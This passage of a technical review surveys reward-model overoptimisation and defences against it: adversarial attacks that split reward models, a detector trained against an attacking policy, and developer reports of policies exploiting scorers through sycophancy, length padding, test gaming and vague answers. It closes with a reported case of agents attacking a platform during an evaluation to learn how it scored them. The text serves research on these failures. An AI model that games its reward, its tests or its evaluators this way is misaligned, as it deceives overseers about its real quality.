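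Suppose that a developer splits a run of total distance d into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k with a newly trained reward model. One round gains

(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)),

so k rounds together gain

R = d(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + β · d · log k.

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With β = 0.5, d = 3 and k = 4, it is 0.5 × 3 × log 4, or about 2.1. If α is 1, a single run of that length ends with a gold reward of 1.35, close to the curve's maximum, and the four-round version ends at 3.43.

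Retraining also moves the peak of the gold reward curve to log d = α/β − 1 + log k, so k rounds let the policy move k times as far before gold reward falls. Since d grows roughly in proportion to training steps, the number of steps before that fall grows roughly in proportion to the number of labelling rounds. If rounds count as defence and steps as attack, the equivalent of the offence–defence slope is 1, compared with about 0.12 in the earlier illustration for extra parameters.

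This result depends heavily on its assumptions:

- α and β stay the same in every round. Each new reward model must be as reliable on the current policy's answers as the first one was on the starting policy's, even though better answers may be harder to tell apart.
- Distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues based this on how KL grew in their own runs.
- The rounds are not too short. The formula promises unlimited gold reward as k grows, which is impossible, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance.

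The worked example may break the third assumption. Each round covers a distance of 0.75, or 0.56 nats of KL divergence. At that distance log d is negative, so the β term adds to gold reward instead of reducing it. This is near the start of the curve, where Gao and colleagues trust their formula least, so the gain of 2.1 may well be too high. Even if the formula holds, retraining does not reduce the regressional error that α reflects.

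*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of retraining, using reward models with 70 million and 160 million parameters and a policy with 410 million. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers, and a policy then trained for 6,000 steps against the new reward model.

The best version pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original state each round. Gold reward turned negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats in the first round, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every design. The larger reward model did better throughout, but the experiment used only one policy size, so it cannot show whether that model would have been as robust against a stronger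 policy.

These results neither confirm nor refute the formula. In the best version, the policy restarted each round, so distances did not accumulate across rounds, and the improvement probably came from having four times as many comparisons. Another version continued from the last policy, as the formula assumes, and did much worse. Its policies overoptimised badly in the early rounds and could not recover, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The formula favours many short rounds, but these rounds ran far past their peaks. A developer who retrains without resetting the policy needs to stop each round early.

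### Averaging several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that if one model overrates an answer, the others will not. The combined score can be the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Averaging helps only with errors that differ between the models. Suppose that each of m reward models has errors with variance v, and that any two models' errors have correlation c. The variance of the average error is then

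v · (c + (1 − c)/m).

If the correlation c between the models' errors is 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance of the error by 40 per cent, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50 per cent. Training also pushes the policy towards high average scores, which are easiest to reach through errors that the models share. The correlation may therefore be higher on the policy's answers than on a random test set.

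Coste, Anwar and colleagues argued in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024) that ensembles are an effective defence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were more cautious in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They used human preference labels, where Coste and colleagues had used labels from a model, and found several real exploits that ensembles did not prevent. They also compared ensembles whose reward models differed only in their final training on preferences with ensembles whose models also differed in pretraining. Models built from the same pretrained network start with the same internal representations, so varying only the final training leaves any weakness in those representations in every member.

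*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an ensemble of reward models reduced three known exploits in policies with 8 billion parameters: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), needless length, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. Ordinary training increased all three. Averaging several reward models removed about 53 per cent of the increase in sycophancy, 61 per cent of the increase in length and 31 per cent of the increase in test gaming. These policies trained against the ensemble itself, so they could search for new ways to exploit it.

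Larger reward models may gain more from being combined. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one when each had 70 million parameters. At 160 million, averaging them and taking their lowest score both came close to the best method by the fourth round. This is one of the few signs that a defence improves with size, but it comes from just two small model sizes.

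### Attacks that split two reward models

Disagreement between reward models can also help a developer find errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Their method, Adv-RM, gives the policy the reward

R₁ − λR₂,

as long as R₁, the score from the model under attack, is above what the starting policy usually gets on that prompt. Otherwise the policy receives a much lower reward. R₂ is the second model's score, and λ was between 8 and 12, so the search mostly looks for answers that the second model dislikes.

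The attack worked on large, highly ranked reward models, even though the attacking policy had only 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often judges agreed that the reward model had preferred a worse answer. For comparison, the table includes answers from a policy trained for three times as long as it took to reach its best quality.

| Reward model | Success, human judges | Success, Llama 405B as judge | Overtrained policy, human judges | Typical exploit |
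|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma, 27B | 100% | 99% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 24% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 82% | 18% | No punctuation |

The three reward models differ in design and training data as well as size, so the falling success rate in the second column can't be attributed to scale alone. But a reward model with 40 times as many parameters as its attacker can still reward answers that people recognise as bad. The 70B result also depends heavily on the judge, since the language model agreed with far fewer of the attacks than people did.

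Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary ones, marked the ordinary answers as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch on the enlarged dataset. The new pairs didn't need human labels, because answers that the two models disagree about this strongly are nearly always bad. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked.

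Policies trained in the ordinary way against the hardened model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a normal reward model. Their best results were only slightly better, so the main benefit was a later and gentler decline.

The reported compute allows a rough comparison with the offence–defence slope. Training an 8B reward model normally took 32 hours of A100 GPU time, and training a policy against it took 192. Two rounds of Adv-RM raised the total from 224 to 672 hours. All the extra compute went into the reward model, whose compute rose 15-fold, from 32 hours to 480, and the policy could train two to three times as long. That corresponds to a slope of between 0.26 and 0.41. Two points are too few to establish a slope, and Bukharin and colleagues hardened reward models of only one size. Adding more compute in this way would probably lower the figure,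 since a third round added almost nothing and using more than about 1,000 attack examples made the policies worse.

The failure of the final attack is also weaker evidence than it seems. The search finds only answers that the two reward models disagree about, and in the controlled experiments both models were copies of one model, trained on the same data in a different order. The search would miss any error that both had learned from the data, and more rounds would not remove it.

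Disagreement also had almost no correlation with gold reward on the starting policy's answers (−0.05), compared with −0.70 on the attack's answers. Penalising disagreement throughout training may therefore add noise until the policy begins to exploit the ensemble.

### Training on edited text

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used a simpler source of labels, the principle that damaging an answer should not raise its score. They altered answers during training and penalised the reward model whenever the altered version scored higher than the original.

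Their combined method used four kinds of change: misspellings and shuffled words, word swaps chosen with the reward model's gradients, inserted unrelated sentences, and small shifts in the numerical representation of the text. Each training example received only one editing step. The later attacks were much stronger, with up to 512 steps and 256 candidate edits per step. Most attacks succeeded if they edited a rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one. Sentence insertions succeeded if the irrelevant text raised the score of a good answer. The table gives results for a 3B reward model.

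| Attack | In the training? | Success before | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and shuffled words | Yes | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | Yes | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Swaps proposed by a language model | No | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| Unrelated sentence | Yes | 2.33% | 0.03% | – | – |

The training nearly tripled the average number of steps needed by the two editing attacks it included. The true increase was larger, because the averages count each failed attack as 512 steps. The attack left out of the training needed 1.7 times as many steps as before but still nearly always succeeded. It replaces words with plausible alternatives, so its edits most resemble what a policy would write. Howe and colleagues found a similar gap when they moved their attack to a different part of the text.

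Tamber and colleagues then trained policies against the hardened reward models, pairing a 3B policy with a 3B reward model and an 8B policy with an 8B one. At both sizes, policies drifted less from their starting point when the reward model had received adversarial training, and least when that training was strongest. Lower drift is consistent with fewer exploits, but it could also occur because the reward model gives fewer rewards for any change, good or bad.

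Comparisons by a language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave some evidence that the policies had also improved. The judge compared the 8B policies with policies trained against the ordinary reward model, at two KL penalty strengths.

| Comparison | Weaker penalty: wins, losses | Stronger penalty: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Medium adversarial training against none | 46.3%, 42.6% | 46.1%, 39.9% |
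| Strong adversarial training against none | 46.5%, 42.5% | 45.8%, 38.9% |
| Medium against strong | 45.6%, 43.4% | 42.1%, 43.2% |

The advantages over no adversarial training were small but statistically significant, while the differences between medium and strong training were not significant. Stronger training therefore reduced drift but did not measurably improve the policy. The strong version did as well as the medium one even though it fitted held-out comparisons worse than the ordinary reward model did. This is another case in which accuracy on fixed pairs did not predict the results of training.

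Tamber and colleagues used models of two sizes, but their results show little about scaling. They ran the editing attacks only on the 3B reward model and the judge's comparisons only on the 8B policies, so neither test covers both sizes. They also scaled the policy and the reward model together, and did not establish how many steps a policy could take before its quality fell.

### A detector trained against an attacker

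Beigi and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and trained a second network, the Auditor, to recognise answers that exploit it. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity just before the final layer turns it into a score, and estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good. An attacking policy, the Hacker, supplies the exploits.

1. The Hacker trains for a high reward-model score, with a bonus for answers that the Auditor considers genuine and a KL penalty that keeps its text readable.
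2. Beigi and colleagues select the Hacker's most suspicious answers as examples of exploitation. The examples of genuine answers are ones that people preferred in the original data.
3. The Auditor learns to separate the two groups. At first it updates once for every five updates of the Hacker, and later only when the Hacker is fooling it. A store of 1,000 past exploits keeps it from forgetting old ones.
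4. The Auditor stops learning, and a new policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's probability and γ is 2 or 3.

The second step has to separate exploits from answers that simply deserve a high score. It compares each of the Hacker's answers with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. If G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, the suspicion score is

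S = (1 − C) · G.

C measures whether the Hacker's answer and the preferred answer differ from the rejected one in the same direction inside the reward model. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. An answer that outscores the preferred one by a full gap has a suspicion score of 0.1 if C is 0.9, and 0.8 if C is 0.2.

In the fourth step, the penalty falls mostly on exploits. Among answers that the reward model scored highly, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine, and exploits 0.21. The reward is multiplied by the square of this probability, so a typical genuine answer keeps 79 per cent of its reward and a typical exploit keeps 4 per cent. This only works if the scores are positive, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it. The genuine answers in that test came from the preference data, so the Auditor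 may partly have learned to recognise the Hacker's writing.

The table shows the results for an 8B Llama model. "Retrained reward model" means that Beigi and colleagues trained the reward model on the Hacker's answers and used no Auditor.

| Training | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Test gaming | Helpfulness | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 | 31.6% |
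| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 | 37.1% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 66.9 | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 72.8 | 37.3% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 | 38.4% |

The Auditor nearly eliminated the increase in sycophancy while keeping almost all the gain in helpfulness, but test gaming still rose almost fivefold from its starting level. Adv-RM left much more of both exploits, which Beigi and colleagues attribute to its two reward models learning the same biases from the same data. If people tend to prefer agreeable answers, both models will learn that preference, and searching for disagreement between them won't reveal it.

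Beigi and colleagues say the Auditor outperforms the retrained reward model because retraining is a single fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor acts throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains, so the policy could in principle get around it too. Fooling the finished Auditor raises the reward, so the policy's training does search for ways to fool it. That search is milder than the Hacker's, and Beigi and colleagues did not report training a new Hacker against the finished Auditor.

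Exploitation spread between tasks more readily than detection did. Training a Hacker only to game coding tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, and training one on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. Auditors transferred well between sycophancy and length, but between either of these and coding they scored only 0.55 to 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A full defence trained on sycophancy still reduced test gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent, whereas one trained on coding reduced it to about 20 per cent. Developers would therefore get only part of the protection against exploits they had not anticipated.

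All the policies and reward models in these tests had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but Beigi and colleagues varied the Auditor's size from 5 million to 85 million. Performance levelled off at 25 million parameters for length, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for test gaming. Subtler exploits needed a larger Auditor, but beyond those sizes the extra parameters improved performance by less than 2 per cent.

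### Editing the scoring layer

The method that needs the least compute requires no training. In most reward models, the last step multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes only those weights.

They first collect pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers a flawed answer to a good one. For each kind of flaw, they average the difference in h between the two answers, which gives a direction associated with being fooled. They then subtract from w the part that lies along these directions:

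w_new = w − α · P · w,

where P picks out that part and α sets the strength of the edit. Moving an answer along one of the directions used to change its score by some amount, and after the edit it changes the score by 1 − α times that amount. With α = 1 the reward model ignores the direction. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, so their edited models penalise what they used to reward. A policy might then gain by moving the opposite way, for instance by writing unnaturally plain answers to avoid a penalty on polish.

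RewardHackBench measures the effect with 1,203 pairs of good and flawed answers. Lawyers wrote or revised 784 of the good answers, which cover law, policy and compliance. A language model then rewrote each one to add a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark. The 13 kinds of flaw include invented authorities, missing steps in an argument and the removal of necessary caveats. One 3B model preferred the good answer in only 21 per cent of the pairs where the flaw was a missing caveat.

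For each reward model, Liu, Bo and colleagues targeted the three or four kinds of professional flaw that it handled worst. The table shows how often each model preferred the good answer, before and after the edit, on 967 pairs held out for testing. The figures for all pairs after the edit are calculated from their results by category.

| Reward model | Parameters | All pairs | Targeted flaws | Other flaws |
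|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5 → 79.7% | 53.2 → 85.5% | 73.1 → 77.5% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0 → 76.4% | 58.9 → 78.9% | 74.2 → 75.4% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.1 → 84.0% | 46.5 → 82.9% | 84.8 → 84.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8 → 88.2% | 75.1 → 92.4% | 85.5 → 86.5% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0 → 80.5% | 67.9 → 90.3% | 72.3 → 76.5% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8B | 71.8 → 78.8% | 57.5 → 87.0% | 75.7 → 76.6% |
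| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1 → 88.1% | 65.9 → 84.4% | 91.2 → 89.6% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9 → 82.9% | 73.2 → 88.4% | 82.8 → 80.9% |

Before the edit, model size did not reliably predict robustness across families. The 20B InternLM2 model did worse than a 3B and an 8B model from other families. Within the InternLM2 family, the 20B model scored about 10 points higher than the 1.8B model. The edit added 6 points to the 1.8B model and 3 to the 20B model, so the edited 1.8B model still did worse than the unedited 20B model.

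The edit improved every model on the targeted flaws, by an average of 24 points, and helped more than fine-tuning on pairs from the same benchmark. It made three models, including the 20B one, slightly worse on the other flaws.

HARVE covers the widest range of model sizes of any method here, but its robustness test is the weakest. The test uses a fixed set of flawed answers, and nobody searched for new ones after the edit or trained a policy against an edited model. The edit also changes only the targeted directions, so any misleading feature outside them can still raise the score.

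### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies reward-model size, policy strength and adversarial training together, so it is unknown whether larger reward models gain more from adversarial training than smaller ones, or whether such a gain would hold against a stronger policy. Howe and colleagues found that larger text classifiers needed fewer attacked examples, which gives some reason for optimism, but the attacker in that study could not apply what it learned on one input to the next.

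A small version of the experiment looks feasible. Testing every combination of three reward-model sizes, three policies and zero, one or two rounds of adversarial training would take 27 policy runs. Based on the compute that Bukharin and colleagues report for 8B models, these runs and the adversarial training would take about 6,600 A100-hours. The experiment should measure the number of steps before gold reward peaks in each run. It should also test each finished reward model against a new adversary, using an attack method that the model's training did not include.

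## What developers report from large training runs

Companies that train large models have the compute for this experiment, but their published accounts mostly describe how they worked around reward model exploitation. DeepSeek used learned reward models only briefly at the end of training. Others corrected or replaced their scorers after policies exploited them. These accounts confirm that exploitation happens in large runs, but offer little evidence on whether a larger scorer would have prevented it.

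### DeepSeek's choice of rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on the same 671-billion-parameter base. The first, R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning alone. Simple programs scored its answers by comparing mathematical results with known ones or running code against test cases, and they also rewarded the correct format. Over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

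One of DeepSeek's two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks was reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward. In the January 2025 preprint, DeepSeek wrote that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. In the revised paper it was firmer, citing "our observation that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking".

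The second reason was that retraining a reward model takes substantial compute and complicates the training process. DeepSeek gives no figure for the compute, but retraining once would probably take fairly little, because its reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, about 2.5 per cent as many responses as R1-Zero generated. The larger burden probably comes from retraining repeatedly, with new labels each time. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for retraining, the number of rounds has to grow with the length of the run.

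### Four hundred steps of learned reward

DeepSeek also trained the second model, R1, to write, edit and answer open questions, tasks that no program can score reliably. It built the helpfulness reward model on R1's architecture, so the reward model was presumably about as large as the policy. An earlier DeepSeek model supplied the labels by comparing each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order. DeepSeek kept only clear preferences and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. A separate reward model scored safety.

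R1's last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 because it found that more steps might lead to reward hacking. If each step still had 512 answers, the learned reward models scored at most about 205,000 answers, while programs had scored 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Those 400 steps are therefore closer in scale to Raychev and colleagues' experiments, where one 4B policy peaked after about 120,000 stories.

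The short phase did not visibly harm coding. R1's rating on Codeforces, a programming competition site, rose from 1746 in the version before this stage to 2029 in the finished model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1 to 87.6 per cent between the same versions. A GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval, so some of that gain could come from exploits that work on many language-model judges, like those Liu and colleagues found.

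The supplement to the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), includes a training curve for the helpfulness reward model. Over about 700 steps, the reward rises while the share of Codeforces problems solved at the first attempt falls. The axis for that share runs only from 28 to 36 per cent, so the fall was probably no more than about eight points.

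DeepSeek presents the curve as an example of reward hacking, but coding performance is an indirect measure of it. The reward model learned only from comparisons on non-reasoning questions, so the policy could have lost coding skill while its general answers improved. In that case, coding would be what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an attribute that the proxy omits. Human ratings of the policy's general answers could have shown whether this happened or whether the policy exploited the reward model's errors. The curve also covers only one reward model, so it can't show whether a larger one would have delayed the decline.

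### A looser KL penalty and no value model

In most of the experiments described so far, the policy stayed fairly close to its starting point. DeepSeek deliberately let its policies move further. It gave the KL penalty a weight of only 0.001, and every 400 steps it replaced the reference model with the latest policy. The penalty therefore limited how fast the policy moved, but not how far it could go. DeepSeek says it did this because training a model to reason at length can take thousands of steps and move it a long way from where it started.

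Resetting the reference policy is less risky when a program checks the answers. With a learned reward model, it removes much of the protection that a KL penalty might offer. Kwa and colleagues assume a fixed starting policy in their more reassuring results, but a policy whose reference moves with it can end up producing text that the original model would almost never write.

DeepSeek also trained with GRPO, which needs no value model. A value model is usually about as large as the policy, so omitting it saves compute. Accurate value predictions are also especially hard to make for long reasoning, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written. DeepSeek chose GRPO for these two reasons, not because policies had exploited value models, so its runs don't add to the evidence from Go about such exploitation.

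### Judges that needed correction

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, kept a learned judge and tried to correct it during training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that, for tasks without a known answer, the judge compared each response with a reference response and scored it −1, 0 or 1. The judge tended to score longer responses higher, regardless of the quality of their reasoning.

Before training the policy, MiniMax tried to remove length bias by giving the judge more varied examples, adding adversarial ones and changing the judge's architecture. These measures "frequently failed" to prevent the bias once reinforcement learning started. MiniMax then monitored the run and recalibrated the judge whenever responses grew longer without improving task success or depth of reasoning. It also clipped and normalised rewards so that extreme scores had less influence.

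MiniMax's run showed several problems also seen in the controlled experiments. The policy could still exploit a score limited to three values, and offline tests of the judge did not show how it would behave during training. Monitoring also works only for exploits that the developer knows to look for. For example, an alarm based on length would not detect an invented citation. MiniMax does not report the judge's size or the number of recalibrations, so we can't estimate how much defence the run needed.

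Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, saw a different exploit in pilot runs for models that answer questions about images. According to *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), it appeared after more than 500 training iterations. When asked to count something, the policy would answer "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some language-model judges gave this a high reward. It answered a question about relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Both questions have definite answers, so a judge can fail even when the task is easy to check. Z.ai then built a separate verifier for each domain, and it recommends testing each one on the kinds of output that policies produce in that domain.

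A later Z.ai run went better. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports no clear evidence of reward hacking during up to roughly 1,000 steps of instruction-following training, and scores on a separate benchmark rose along with the reward. The feedback combined programmed rules, a trained reward model and a model that wrote critiques. Rules can check many instructions, such as word limits, so the result doesn't show how robust the two models would have been on their own. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar mixture and warns that outcome reward models, which score a finished answer, are efficient but more susceptible to reward hacking.

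The fastest failure was in *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic conversation. Within a few steps, a policy trained against the scalar reward model WorldPM had lengthened its responses to the maximum allowed. A judge trained for empathy was much more robust. But *Echo-N1* attributes WorldPM's preference for length to its training data, so the comparison does not show that judges are generally more robust than scalar models.

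In these accounts, failures began after as few as a few steps and as many as 500 or more, and one run had no clear failure after 1,000. These step counts can't be used to compare robustness directly, because steps can differ in how many answers they involve and how much they change the policy.

### Exploits in the scoring formula

Some exploits depend more on the formula that turns a judge's verdicts into a reward than on the judge's errors. *ScalePRM* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, found two opposite examples when a judge marked each step of a solution.

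In one version, the share of correct steps made up 40 per cent of the step-based reward. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. For example, a solution with six correct steps out of ten has a share of 0.6. Splitting the six correct steps into 16 raises the share to 16 out of 20, or 0.8, which adds 0.08 to the reward without improving the mathematics.

Another version divided each correct step's reward by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a solution written as a single step could earn 1. The policy therefore put its entire solution into one step.

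A third exploit did involve the judge's verdict. When the format was unrestricted, policies ended their solutions with unrelated problems they had already solved, and the judge rewarded them. *ScalePRM* lists simple rules to prevent this, such as allowing only one final answer and nothing after it. A programmed check can therefore protect a learned judge by restricting what the policy can submit.

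*FAPO* (2025) reports a related problem with step-by-step rewards, where the policy tended to write out only the reasoning steps it was confident about. The paper identifies reward hacking as the main algorithmic obstacle to using judges in large-scale reinforcement learning. Compute is another obstacle, but running the judge separately from the policy's training, along with other measures, kept the increase in training time below 20 per cent.

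### Rubrics that change during training

Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge applies to an answer, make open-ended tasks easier to score, but a policy can learn to satisfy the criteria superficially. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this reward hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality measure that depends on neither the training judge nor its rubrics. It finds that the hacking begins late in training, so a short trial may miss it.

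The proposed remedy is to randomly leave out some criteria at each training step. The judge scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so comparisons between them stay fair. A policy then gains less from any single badly written criterion. But this does not correct the judge, and an exploit that works on most criteria will still earn a high score.

Developers can also add criteria when they discover an exploit. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that the training method for DR Tulu, a research agent from the Allen Institute for AI, continuously generates negative rules for exploits that appear during training. This updates the scorer without retraining the judge, which avoids part of the burden that discouraged DeepSeek, but something must still detect each exploit first.

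### What programmed checks leave out

DeepSeek's training data for R1 were divided fairly evenly between tasks that a program could score and tasks that needed a learned reward model.

| Type of task | Prompts | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a known answer |
| Programming competitions | 17,000 | Hidden test cases |
| Software bugs | 8,000 | Unit tests |
| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
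| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check |
| General helpfulness | 66,000 | Learned reward model |
| Harmlessness | 12,000 | Learned reward model |

A program that compares a number with the known answer isn't trained on examples, so it doesn't become less reliable on unfamiliar text. Flattery, extra length and gibberish get no reward if the final answer is wrong. The check works the same way however far the policy has moved, which is why DeepSeek could train against such checks for thousands of steps.

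The policy can still exploit whatever the program fails to check. A correct final answer may follow from faulty reasoning, and wrong code may pass an incomplete set of tests. DeepSeek made the tests more reliable for the competition problems it used in supervised training. It had a language model write programs that generate test cases, then kept the tests that accepted known correct solutions and rejected known incorrect ones. Any remaining gaps resemble the flaws in Pan and colleagues' hand-written rewards, which more capable agents sometimes exploited more.

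Programmed checks also restrict which tasks developers can use. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. MiniMax excluded proofs too, along with true-or-false questions that a policy could answer by guessing. Writing and advice may have no single correct answer to check. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Emma Jordan, a reinforcement-learning researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, calls human reading preferences an imperfect fit for reward-based training because they are subjective.

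For these tasks, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. It describes scaling reinforcement learning without a reliable scorer as an open challenge. DeepSeek limited the optimisation pressure to what its reward models could withstand, but did not show that better reward models could withstand more.

### Self-reports and an outside investigation

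The teams that trained these models also chose what to publish about them. DeepSeek warned of reward hacking in its January 2025 preprint but published the curve only later, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version. That supplement also disclosed R1's training cost for the first time, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Developers have more to gain from describing exploits they fixed than ones they could not, and they cannot report exploits they never noticed.

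The accounts also come mainly from companies that release their models' parameters, and these companies may not be typical of the industry. Developers disclose little about the size of their scorers, and none here reports repeating a large run with only the scorer's size changed. Z.ai's better result with GLM-4.5, for instance, came with different tasks, a different model and a different mixture of rewards.

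In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a July 2026 incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The agents seemed to act mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them, which bears on whether policies can reason about their scorers. Gao and colleagues judged in 2022 that their own policies were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, but that assumption no longer looks safe for the most capable models.

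The scorer in this incident was part of an evaluation, not a reward model used in training. The agents also misunderstood part of how it worked. Still, if a policy reasoned about a reward model as these agents did about the scorer, the number of training steps that earlier policies needed to exploit it would be a poor guide to how long it would remain robust.
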